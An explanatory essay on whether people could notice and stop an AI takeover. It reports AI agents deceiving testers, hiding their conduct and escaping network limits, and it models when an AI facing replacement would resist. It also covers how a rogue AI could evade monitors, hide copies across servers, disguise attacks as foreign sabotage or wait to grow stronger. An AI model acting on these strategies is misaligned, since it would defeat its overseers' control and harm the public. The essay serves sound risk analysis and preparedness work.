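If one robot could replace one worker, building tens of millions of robots at the slower rate would take ten years or a little longer. That is close to the forecast of Cotra, who thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion affordable robots, which also fits the slower rate. Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about whether today's robots are good enough to start counting from now. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years below 10%, with a median of about 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

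The robots' reliability matters as well as their number. If each robot lasted only a week, the AI would have only the latest week's output, and the times in the middle column would rise by nearly seven years. But Lee says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Cotra also thinks an AI might skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves, perhaps partly biological. Lee doesn't rule that out but thinks it could take decades.

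The world already has millions of robots of other kinds, including drones, self-driving vehicles and household machines. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that these could be "a software update away" from serving an AI-enabled adversary. A flaw shared by many robots might let an attacker, possibly a rogue AI, take control of them all at once. The researchers add that if robots had taken over much of the repair work, there might be too few trained people to fix the damage.

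A delivery drone can block a road or hurt someone, but it can't repair an electrical transformer. An AI could therefore be able to attack people with hijacked robots long before robots could do all the work it needs people for. An early takeover attempt might still succeed, because the AI could use the robots it had to threaten the people it still needed.

Vermeer and his colleagues recommend designing robots for particular jobs and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities, though they admit that most restrictions would have an economic cost. Lee expects the market to favour specialised machines anyway, because he thinks it will usually be cheaper to pair one with a person who does the last 1% to 5% of the job. If that continues, production could become almost entirely automated and still stop without people.

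### Which barriers delay a takeover and which could prevent one

Some physical barriers only delay an AI, because it could overcome them with enough work or because people are already removing them for their own reasons. Stuxnet crossed an air gap after a few years of effort, and an AI that could study many targets at once might need less time. Companies have good reasons to build better robots and automate chip factories. Cotra expects the AI industry to adopt such automation within a couple of years after it becomes possible. An AI willing to wait could let people do most of this work for it.

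The need for human labour is a stronger barrier, but it does not prevent every kind of takeover. Killing everyone would also kill the workers an AI needs, so a sudden extermination by a far-sighted AI is very unlikely until robots can do the work. An AI could instead rule people who went on working. But as long as it needed millions of workers, they could refuse to work and make it impossible for the AI to keep power. Cotra and Lee's forecasts suggest that this dependence could last anywhere from five years to well over fifty.

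Keeping weapons off networks and requiring people to fire them could delay a takeover by force. To get past this barrier, an AI has to deceive the people involved, build its own weapons, or wait for a government to connect existing ones to networks. Becoming better at mining or making chips isn't enough. The Pentagon's use of Maven suggests that governments may connect a lot if they think it will help them win wars. Requiring a person to fire a weapon also gives no protection if that person trusts whatever the computer recommends, and workers can't refuse to work for an AI if they don't know they are doing so.

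## Whether people would notice, coordinate and win

People who doubt that an AI could win often expect humanity to fight back and win easily. Humans hold all the territory, command the armies and run the power stations. Nearly all of them would lose from a takeover, so they share a reason to stop one. The AI would depend on data centres, which are relatively few and could not survive an air raid. They are also easy to find, because they are enormous and use as much electricity as a town.

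These advantages help only if people realise what is happening, enough of them act together, and they have a way of stopping the AI that does less harm than the AI would.

### Recognising the signs

Intelligence agencies try to predict wars by deciding in advance what an enemy would do before attacking, such as moving fuel and field hospitals towards a border, and then watching for it. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has applied this method to AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, list seven kinds of behaviour to watch for:

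- pursuing hidden goals while appearing obedient
- manipulating people
- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- skilfully pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation
- drifting away from the behaviour that training produced

Researchers have already seen examples of all seven behaviours, so people now learn little from finding another. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues therefore propose a warning scale from 0 to 5. At level 1, the behaviour appears only in research and controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in AI systems that people are using, and level 3 covers repeated patterns in those systems. The signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more of the behaviours in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and attempts to correct the AI don't work.

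The incidents of 2026 are hard to place on this scale. In the worst case at the UK's AI Security Institute, the agent deceived and manipulated people and then tried to conceal it, which suggests level 4. But this happened during a test, which suggests level 1. Officials could cite level 1 to calm the public or level 4 to argue for emergency powers.

A monitor also has to pick out real plots from many harmless events. Suppose a company's AIs carry out 10 million tasks a day, one of which is part of a takeover attempt. A monitor that flags 99% of such tasks and one in 10,000 harmless ones will almost certainly flag that task, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms that day. Staff who have already dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss the real one too.

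Large plots are harder to hide, however. If a takeover needs 1,000 copies of an AI to misbehave, and each has only a 0.5% chance of giving itself away, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993, or about 99%

People would therefore probably notice something, but it is much less certain that they would understand it. OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face, but went ahead with the tests. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that AI companies and governments had no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, they can easily treat each new sign as a fault to repair rather than an emergency.

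### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has tried to find out what senior officials would do in an attack. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players acted as the US President's main national security advisers. At the start, they learned that a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible.

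The second half was set a week later. The players learned that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled, which had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

The identity of the attacker mattered because the best response to one suspect would undermine the response to another. If China was behind the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted to act first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were behind it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States would struggle to get that help while preparing to fight China.

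A rogue AI could exploit this by making its attack look like a government's. The deception might not have to last long, since a few days of military preparations could destroy the trust that the two countries would need afterwards. The problem would probably be harder in reality than in the exercise, because the organisers told the players who the attacker was. Real officials might still be arguing about who was responsible months later.

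The players found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They could strengthen the defences around critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might control, and plan how to disable dangerous robots. But they didn't know which systems were most at risk, or whether the government could shut down one group of machines without shutting down all of them. Private companies own most of this equipment, and some of the robots come from abroad. The players also wanted backups for finance, food and health care, and a private channel to China set up before the crisis.

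They disagreed about what to ask of ordinary people. Some thought civilians should help by destroying machines that the AI might use. Others worried that civilians would smash equipment the country needed to recover.

Many players in the exercise thought an effective response to the rogue agents might be nearly impossible. Their pessimism is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the scenario began with the agents already widespread. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and junior analysts made up most of one group. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would need to know than of who would win.

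RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on "societal warfare" covers seven later games with a human attacker. In these games, China stirred up Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players again struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. They concluded that the propaganda worked more because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies than because it was convincing. An AI that wanted to prevent a united response could use the same distrust.

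### Covid-19 and the incidents of 2026

The response to Covid-19 is the best recent evidence of what people can do about a sudden global threat. China reported the first cluster of cases on the last day of 2019. By early April 2020, governments had told about half the world's people to stay at home, at enormous cost, and the first vaccines were in use by the end of the year. Few people would have thought this possible in 2019. In *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, a Democratic congressional aide cited cooperation over Covid and the 2008 financial crisis as a reason to think Washington could unite against a dangerous AI.

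Countries cooperated less well with each other. Many banned exports of masks, rich countries bought most of the early vaccines, and governments still disagree about where the virus came from. The disease spread everywhere, but each country that slowed it saved lives even if its neighbour did nothing. A partial response might be worth much less against an AI that needed only one country to shelter it.

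A virus also can't offer a government money to keep its borders open, or persuade people that the last outbreak was a hoax. In other ways an AI would be easier to fight than a virus. Switching off data centres would hurt the economy, but families could still visit each other and children could still go to school.

Governments have done far less about the AI incidents of 2026. In *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*, Sanger and Volz describe a letter from more than 1,300 computer scientists asking the industry to slow down and the government to step in. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a global slowdown, and his rivals Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported him. Sanger and Volz found almost no substantive response from Washington. President Trump said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction and was more worried about losing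 the race with China.

This inaction is poor evidence of how governments would respond to a disaster, because nobody had died in these break-ins. Most governments acted on Covid only once hospitals were filling up. Many AI insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. If they are right, the reaction could be much stronger. A takeover that started with such a disaster would probably meet a fast response, so a careful AI would avoid causing one until it was ready.

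OpenAI acted without waiting for the government. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks in August while it improved its security, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also extended its monitoring, which had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. Under the new rules, staff should pause the activity behind a serious alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

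The new rules didn't work as intended the following month. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes how an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and used it to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and someone began investigating three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically, staff were unsure whether to stop it, and it continued for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models for a second time. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

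In November, OpenAI introduced a central system called Control Room that can stop a research job within 35 seconds. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that a model needs permission from Control Room each time it produces output. If Control Room breaks down, every model that relies on it stops too.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or monitoring system gives the order. They don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, which caused nearly all of the delay in September. But monitors can now give the order themselves. If one had done so as soon as it raised the alarm, the September run would have ended in about 16 minutes instead of nearly three hours.

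Control Room works because the models run on OpenAI's machines. A stolen copy on someone else's server would not go through its permission checks. Some members of both parties in Congress want a law requiring a kill switch on advanced AI, but experts told Axios that switching off every AI system might not be practical. People around the world have already downloaded many models that no company can recall.

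### How small forces have won

The argument for human victory assumes people would be on the same side. Kokotajlo questions this in an essay about Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque, the commander who built Portugal's empire in the Indian Ocean. He argues that a small force with modest advantages in technology and cunning can take over a large region within a few years, partly by turning the people there against one another.

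Cortés is the clearest example of an attacker who relied on local allies. When he besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had fewer than a thousand Spaniards but tens of thousands of local allies, most of them from cities that had suffered under Aztec rule. The Aztecs had driven him out the year before and killed hundreds of his men. He survived because the people of Tlaxcala, old enemies of the Aztecs, took him in. Afonso also recovered from defeat with local help. He captured the port of Goa in 1510, lost it within months, and took it back before the end of the year. Defeating an attacker once may not be enough if somebody is willing to shelter what remains.

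An AI might find shelter in much the same way. A government that was losing a war could accept its help with weapons, and a criminal gang could rent it servers in return for stolen money. Suppose each of the world's 193 UN member states had a 98% chance of refusing such an offer, and that each decided independently. The chance that all of them would refuse is

0.98¹⁹³ ≈ 0.02, or about 2%

In practice, governments would watch each other, and a strong threat from the great powers might deter all of them from allying with the AI. One small ally would be much less useful than Tlaxcala was to Cortés if every other country cut it off or attacked it. The AI would need an ally that others were afraid to attack, such as a state with nuclear weapons.

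Historians have good reasons to object to this comparison. Cortés's allies did most of the fighting, and they fought for their own goals. Many of them probably thought they were using the Spaniards. Smallpox also reached the Aztec capital before the final siege and killed the emperor who had driven Cortés out. Kokotajlo replies that Afonso succeeded without the help of disease. But Afonso mostly captured ports and left the inland kingdoms alone, and he failed to take Aden in 1513.

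Famous conquerors such as Cortés and Pizarro are the ones who succeeded, so anyone who looked only at them would greatly overestimate a small expedition's chances. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survived.

The Aztecs and Incas had never dealt with Europeans. Atahualpa walked into Pizarro's trap eleven years after the Aztec capital fell, apparently without having heard about it. Today, news of such an attack would reach every government within hours, and people have been writing about AI takeover for decades. This awareness is probably the most important difference from the conquests, and it makes an open alliance with a rogue AI much less likely. It protects less against an AI that its partners don't recognise as rogue. The Tlaxcalans knew they were dealing with foreigners, but a government might think it was only buying a better weapons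 system.

### An AI in known data centres

If people identified a rogue AI and knew where it was running, they would be in a strong position. The owner could cut the power. If the owner refused, the government could send the police or the army, and if the government was protecting the AI, another country could attack the site.

States have been thinking about such attacks for other reasons. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a country that seemed close to a decisive lead in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as bombing data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope the threat would keep any country from trying to dominate the others. The same abilities could stop a rogue AI whose hosts wouldn't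 turn it off.

Sabotage could also make a takeover easier. A country that expects attacks on its data centres has a reason to put them underground, guard them with missiles and give them their own power supplies. These defences would protect a rogue AI just as well. It could also disguise its own attacks as foreign sabotage, or convince its hosts that a report of its misbehaviour was an enemy trick. RAND's players faced a similar confusion. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States put avoiding disaster ahead of either winning the AI race or slowing it down.

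The world's AI chips in January 2026 would fill about 50 sites the size of the largest data centre of June 2025, though they are spread over many more. A major power could find and disable that many buildings if it had to, especially with its rivals' help. Disabling them all would be harder to justify if the rogue AI was in only a few of them and nobody knew which.

### An AI spread across many machines

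An escaped AI could rent or steal computers in dozens of countries. It would have much less computing power, but people couldn't end the danger by bombing a building. By the token count used earlier, a typical AI server with eight chips does the work of about 120 people, so 1,000 hidden servers would do the work of about 120,000 people. If investigators found 99% of the servers, the remaining ten could still do the work of about 1,200 people. If the AI then doubled its servers every week, it would be back to 1,000 in under seven weeks.

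However, if just 1% of the world's AI chips ran loyal AIs looking for the last ten servers, the searchers would outnumber the AI's 1,200 workers by nearly 2,000 to one. Server companies could require customers to prove their identity, and banks could look for suspicious payments. The AI would have to keep earning money and renting machines without making a mistake. It would do much better if the AIs sent to find it decided to help it instead.

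An escaped AI might also have trouble becoming more intelligent. The scenario in *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* begins with an AI that escapes because it thinks building its own successor would be too risky. Like human developers, a misaligned AI can't assume that a more capable model would share its goals. If it couldn't solve that problem, people might face an opponent of roughly human ability throughout the search, but otherwise they might be facing something much more intelligent by the end.

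### Three last resorts

If the AI had spread too widely for a search to contain it, governments might consider measures that affected the whole world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, who led RAND's study of extinction, examines three that the United States might be able to use quickly and alone. He assumes the worst kind of opponent: an AI that has spread around the world or soon will, threatens people on a large scale, and can keep going without human maintenance. He doesn't give probabilities, but he thinks none of the three would be reliable.

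| Measure | Prospects | Main obstacles | Likely damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space | Probably not viable | Buildings shield electronics; other countries might retaliate | Loss of power and communications over huge areas, perhaps nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | Might slow the AI for a time but wouldn't remove it | Too many routes, owners and countries | Severe disruption of finance, emergency services and industry |
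| AI that hunts the rogue AI | The most promising, but speculative | It must be powerful enough to win and still obey people | Less than the others, unless people lose control of it too |

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can overload electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

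15 million ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

Even then, the AI might survive. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and data centres may be built in a similar way. Without trying it, nobody can be sure how much equipment would fail. The pulse would be more likely to damage the power grid, which would hurt the AI but also leave people without the electricity and communications they need to fight it. Other nuclear powers would see missiles launched without warning and might fire back.

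Shutting down the internet would be less violent but technically very difficult, because its designers wanted it to survive damage. The United States could try to disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, but it would need to control most of the world's largest network companies, many of them foreign. It might have more success with the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run the top level of that directory, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. If the top level were shut down, most lookups would fail after about a day. But people need the names much more than an AI does, since an AI could store the numbers and use them directly.

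Physically cutting the connections would be more thorough. Undersea cables carry more than 99% of internet traffic between continents, and over 600 are in use or planned. Networks also meet at more than 1,500 exchange points. Disabling the busiest cables and exchanges would disrupt most traffic, but private lines and satellites would still work. All of these methods could stop an AI from spreading or coordinating its copies, but none would delete it from the machines it was already on. People would then have to find those machines without using the internet.

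The third measure would use other AIs against the rogue AI. One kind, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto as many computers as possible and use up their processing power so that the rogue AI couldn't. The other would find the rogue AI and delete it. Either would have to be good at breaking into computers, which seemed more speculative when Vermeer wrote in November 2025 than it does after the incidents of 2026. The AI searching for the rogue AI would have entire data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it could steal.

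But Vermeer suspects that a hunter AI powerful enough to win might need the same independence that made the rogue AI dangerous. Restrictions that kept the hunter obedient could also make it lose. A built-in off switch would help people afterwards, but the rogue AI might find it first.

He suggests that the measures might work better together, with the hunting AI going first and an internet shutdown then making it harder for whatever survives to spread. He left out some options that may be more useful, such as cutting power to particular data centres, because they can't reach the whole world at once. These local measures would work much better if many countries carried them out together, so he emphasizes planning before a crisis. His pessimism applies to a country that waits until the AI is everywhere and then acts alone.

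He also assumes that the AI can maintain itself, which makes its position stronger than it would be in the near future. An AI that still relied on human workers would have to keep the power on and spare parts arriving throughout the fight. Measures that only slowed it down might then be enough, because people could use the time to find it while its equipment wore out.

### Costly or impossible to reverse

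Ross Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends different preparations depending on whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If it would be extremely costly, governments need a plan for containing the AI, removing it and repairing the damage. If it would be impossible, no emergency plan will help, so people have to strengthen their defences beforehand until they could recover from the same attack, even at great cost.

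Containing an AI means cutting it off from what it needs to operate worldwide, which Gruetzemacher lists as data centres, networks, robots, factories and power. In the most severe cases he would shut down critical infrastructure and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. People would then have to remove the AI before they turned anything back on. An AI that was fighting back might have left dormant copies on many kinds of devices, and any of these could restart it.

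He treats accidents differently from deliberate attacks. If many AIs got into an unplanned, destructive competition, automatic circuit breakers could stop them, much as stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too fast. Breaking the connection might end the problem, because the AIs wouldn't be trying to get around the breakers. A deliberate attacker would adapt, so governments would need a series of increasingly drastic measures and someone with the authority to order them.

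An incident can move from costly to impossible while people are still deciding what it is. OpenAI took eleven days to notice that its agents had reached the internet in July. If they had spent that time copying themselves, and the number of copies had doubled every day, each original would have become

2¹¹ = 2,048 copies

Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of enough resources before anyone detects it. In this example, the number of copies would have grown by only about 7% during a delay of two and a half hours. Noticing the problem on the first day would have helped more than using any of Vermeer's last resorts on the eleventh.

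Ordinary preparations can also make leaders more willing to act in time. A president who believes a week without power would starve millions will hesitate to cut it off, and the AI could use the delay to spread. Stored food and medicine, and hospitals that can run on their own electricity, make a shutdown less harmful and therefore easier to order. Gruetzemacher thinks governments could start these preparations immediately, because they don't require anyone to slow AI development or agree about how dangerous it is. They would also be useful in a war, a pandemic or an ordinary power cut.

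## How the answer changes the risk of takeover

Some of these preparations would be expensive, and whether they are worth the money depends partly on how likely a takeover is. For a takeover to happen, the world would have to be vulnerable, somebody would have to build an AI capable of taking over, and the AI would have to want power and try to get it. Carlsmith estimated the probability of each in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first made public in April 2021.

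### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith estimates the chance that by 2070 AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He splits the path to catastrophe into six steps and gives each one a probability, given that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands how power works, and beats the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | 65% |
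| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned AIs seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Vulnerability matters most at the fifth step of Carlsmith's argument. An AI could do a trillion dollars of damage, about six times as much as Hurricane Katrina, and still be a long way from ruling the world. Carlsmith thinks people might start to respond effectively at that point, but he is far from sure.

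Someone who agrees with Carlsmith about everything else but thinks our defences are strong might give the fifth step only 10%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × **0.10** × 0.95 ≈ 0.013, or about 1.3%

Someone who thinks the defences are hopeless might give it 90%:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × **0.90** × 0.95 ≈ 0.116, or about 11.6%

The second person sees nine times as much risk as the first. But even if success were certain, the total would be only about 12.8%, because Carlsmith thinks the first four steps probably won't all happen. Strong defences could therefore make the risk tiny whatever the other numbers are. For the risk to be large, the other steps must be likely too, however weak the defences.

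In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He wrote that his estimates in general had shifted. If he had changed only the fifth step, he would have had to raise his estimate for that step from 40% to at least 78%. He asks readers not to take any of the numbers too seriously. When he tried low and high values for each step, the overall estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

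Multiplying several steps together may also lower the estimated risk. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks how people could avoid a catastrophe, instead of how they would reach a state in which catastrophe was extremely unlikely. Suppose reaching that state meant solving alignment, restraining every careless developer, and keeping this up for decades. With an 80% chance at each, people would succeed only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Carlsmith restated his argument with fewer steps, and again in terms of what has to go right, and got a risk of about 5% each time. But he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones, so this is only a weak check.

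### Where the superforecasters disagreed

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, about the same six steps. Carlsmith reports the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. By May 2023, their median answers were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%.

They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much less worried about the rest. Multiplying their answers gives about a 10% chance of a trillion dollars of damage, not far below Carlsmith's 13.5%. The chance that humanity loses power is about 0.5%, roughly a tenth of his figure. Nearly all of that gap comes from the fifth step, where he gave 40% and they gave 5%. On these numbers, the main disagreement is about whether people could stop AI after it had done enormous harm, since the two sides mostly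 agree on how likely that harm is.

Their low estimate for the fourth step may also reflect confidence in our defences. One reason Carlsmith gives for doubting that step is that people would have seen smaller failures by then and might have responded well.

The superforecasters' numbers are not very stable either. Multiplying their medians for the six steps gives about 0.2%, but they answered 1% when asked directly for the chance that all six would happen. Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not change it much, because the superforecasters' written arguments had not persuaded him and he was unsure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future.

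### When trying is worth it to the AI

An AI's chance of success also affects whether it tries, so changing only the fifth step is not quite right. Carlsmith now thinks he was too vague about this in 2021. Showing that an AI would find power useful does not establish that it would seek power, because it might have better reasons not to.

In his later essay on vulnerability, Carlsmith compares the AI's best way of going rogue with its best way of behaving. He considers how much the AI would value success, how bad failure would be for it, how it feels about what it would have to do to succeed, and how satisfied it would be if it behaved. In his example, an employee thinking of hacking the company's payment system might want the money but hold back because they could go to prison, dislike stealing, or already earn enough.

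A simple formula covers part of this. Suppose that success is worth S to the AI, failure is worth F, and normal good behaviour is worth N. If its chance of success is p, trying is worth pS + (1 − p)F on average. That is more than N only when

p > (N − F) ÷ (S − F)

Take an AI that cares only about proving as many theorems as possible. If it ruled the world, it could use every computer for mathematics, which is worth 100 to it. As a research assistant it still proves plenty of theorems, which is worth 40. If it tried to take over and failed, its developers would retrain it to do something else, which is worth 0. It should try only if its chance of success is above

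(40 − 0) ÷ (100 − 0) = 0.4, or 40%

Defences that kept the AI's chance of success down to 30% would stop it from attempting a takeover, even though they would fail almost a third of the time if it tried.

Now suppose the AI learns that its developers will replace it next month with a model that has no interest in mathematics. Behaving well is now worth only 2, because it has just a few weeks of theorems left:

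(2 − 0) ÷ (100 − 0) = 0.02, or 2%

The same defences would not deter an AI with almost nothing to lose. It might attempt a takeover even if it expected to fail 19 times out of 20.

### How deterrence changes the total

People could deter the first AI by making failure worse for it or good behaviour more rewarding, as well as by making success less likely. If failure were worth −100 to it, its threshold would rise from 40% to 70%. Making its normal work worth 70 would have the same effect. Carlsmith is extremely wary of punishing AIs to keep them safe, and he thinks there may be moral reasons to make them more satisfied anyway. Developers could also promise the second AI that they would keep a copy of it and let it return to mathematics later. If it believed them, its threshold might return to 40%. But it would need a reason to believe them, and Davidson and Finnveden found the same difficulty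 with deals between people and AIs.

Defences therefore reduce the risk in two ways, by stopping some attempts and by discouraging others. Suppose that, as far as anyone knows, the AI's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The chance that the AI tries then equals its chance of success.

| Chance of success | Chance that the AI tries | Chance of takeover | Chance of a failed attempt |
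|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 9% |
| 60% | 60% | 36% | 24% |
| 40% | 40% | 16% | 24% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 9% |

Cutting the chance of success from 40% to 10% makes takeover 16 times less likely with deterrence, but only four times less likely without it. The last column shows that if defences start out very weak, improving them leads to more failed attempts at first, so a rise in failures would not prove that the defences were getting worse.

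The same reasoning widens the range in Carlsmith's calculation. If his 65% for the fourth step were proportional to the chance of success at the fifth, a 10% chance of success would lower it to about 16%, making the overall risk 0.3% instead of 1.3%. A 90% chance would raise it to its maximum of 100%, making the overall risk about 18% instead of 11.6%. This probably exaggerates the effect, because an AI with no hope of taking over the world could still steal a trillion dollars, and better defences against takeover might not deter it.

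### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out scruples. An AI might want to rule the world but refuse to kill anyone to do it. Carlsmith thinks scruples would give little protection if takeover were easy in many different ways, because the AI could probably find a way that didn't violate them. But he thinks they might block most routes if people could reliably give an AI several at once, such as scruples against lying, manipulation and hacking. Ordinary defences make scruples more useful by closing some routes, since the remaining ones may require things the AI is unwilling to do.

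Deterrence also depends on what the AI believes about its chances, which may be wrong. An AI that overestimates itself will attack strong defences and lose. One that thinks it is in a simulation may not worry about failure. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation while it broke into a real company. People could try to correct such mistakes by showing that their defences work without explaining how, for instance by announcing how often their tests catch rogue behaviour. Publishing everything about the defences would help an AI defeat them.

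The value of success can also vary. An AI that needs partners must share what it wins. It may also damage what it wants to rule, which Carlsmith compares to conquering a country by destroying its people, infrastructure and resources. If a war would wreck the chip factories and halve the value of success, the mathematical AI's threshold would rise from 40% to 80%.

Some AIs may not plan far enough ahead for any of this to matter. Carlsmith points out that an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task has no time to gain much power, even if power would be useful. Other AIs might gain power gradually instead of deciding once whether to attempt takeover. They could take a little extra computing power, see whether anyone noticed, and then take a little more, risking much less each time than in an open takeover attempt. The formula would then apply to each step separately, and defences would have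 to make the small steps unattractive too.

### Waiting or acting early

An AI that expects to grow stronger has a reason to wait. Suppose it has a 20% chance of success today and would have a 60% chance in a year, once people had given it access to more systems. If people have a 5% chance of discovering its plans each month, its overall chance after waiting is

0.95¹² × 0.6 ≈ 0.32, or about 32%

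So the AI does better to wait. But if people have a 10% chance of discovering it each month, its chance of success from waiting falls to about 17%, and it would do better to act now, with a 20% chance. Good monitoring can therefore push an AI to act while it is still weak. It might also make the AI give up, because a 20% chance may be too low to be worth trying.

An AI that expects its developers to replace it may act early for the reason in the second example. AI companies release new models every few months, so many models could be in this position. These early attempts would often come from fairly weak AIs with poor odds of success, which is better for people than patient attempts by strong ones. But an AI that expects its successor to share its goals has no need to hurry, since the successor could carry out the takeover.

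People might also act first. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies a standard theory of why countries fight, called the bargaining model. War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually some deal that both would prefer. Suppose that people and AIs are dividing resources worth 100, that each side has an even chance of winning a war, and that fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 40 to each of them:

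0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40

Any division that gives both sides more than 40 is better for both than fighting. Goldstein looks at why they might fight anyway.

The AIs and people might disagree about who would win. If the AIs think they have an 80% chance, they expect to get 70 from a war. If people think their own chance is 60%, they expect 50. These add up to 120, so no division of 100 can satisfy both sides. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before.

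The balance of power might also be changing. Suppose the AIs' chance of winning will rise from 50% to 90% within a year. War would then be worth nothing to people and 80 to the AIs, so the AIs could demand at least 80. People who expect this would do better to fight now, while war is still worth 40 to them. The AIs could promise not to use their future strength, but nobody could make them keep the promise.

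A war between humans and AIs might be hard to keep limited. Human armies sometimes agree to spare cities or treat prisoners well because each side has its own cities and captured soldiers to protect. AIs may have neither, so Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs could easily find limits that each would expect the other to respect.

He restricts his argument to AIs that are roughly as powerful as people. Much stronger AIs would have no need to bargain, and people could switch off much weaker ones without a war. The danger he describes therefore arises in the period between, when AIs can fight back but can't be sure of winning. If people are likely to strike first in that period, AIs also have a reason to hide how strong they are becoming, which makes the two sides more likely to disagree about who would win.

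Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and designing AIs that analyse information more like people do. He also suggests giving AIs a role in democratic politics, or even some territory, so that they have something to lose. Limiting growth directly addresses the problem of shifting power. Giving AIs territory is much riskier, because the AIs Karnofsky describes need territory they control to become safe from shutdown.

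Some conflicts might end in a compromise. Carlsmith's 2021 report considers cases where people can't remove a rogue AI without unacceptable losses, perhaps because it has too many hidden copies or controls powerful weapons, and they end up sharing power with it. He thinks the situation would already be dire, and he doubts the arrangement would last, because the AI would still have reasons to want more power. Goldstein's model also suggests that a compromise might not last, since it holds only while neither side is growing much stronger than the other.

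### What people learn from failed attempts

A failed takeover attempt could make the next one less likely to succeed. Carlsmith's 2021 report describes a scenario in which rogue AIs steal money or seize infrastructure, people contain them, and the shock leads to product recalls, new laws and international agreements. He points out that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to use much less nuclear power, probably less than they should have. People have also held back from cloning humans, though mostly for ethical reasons.

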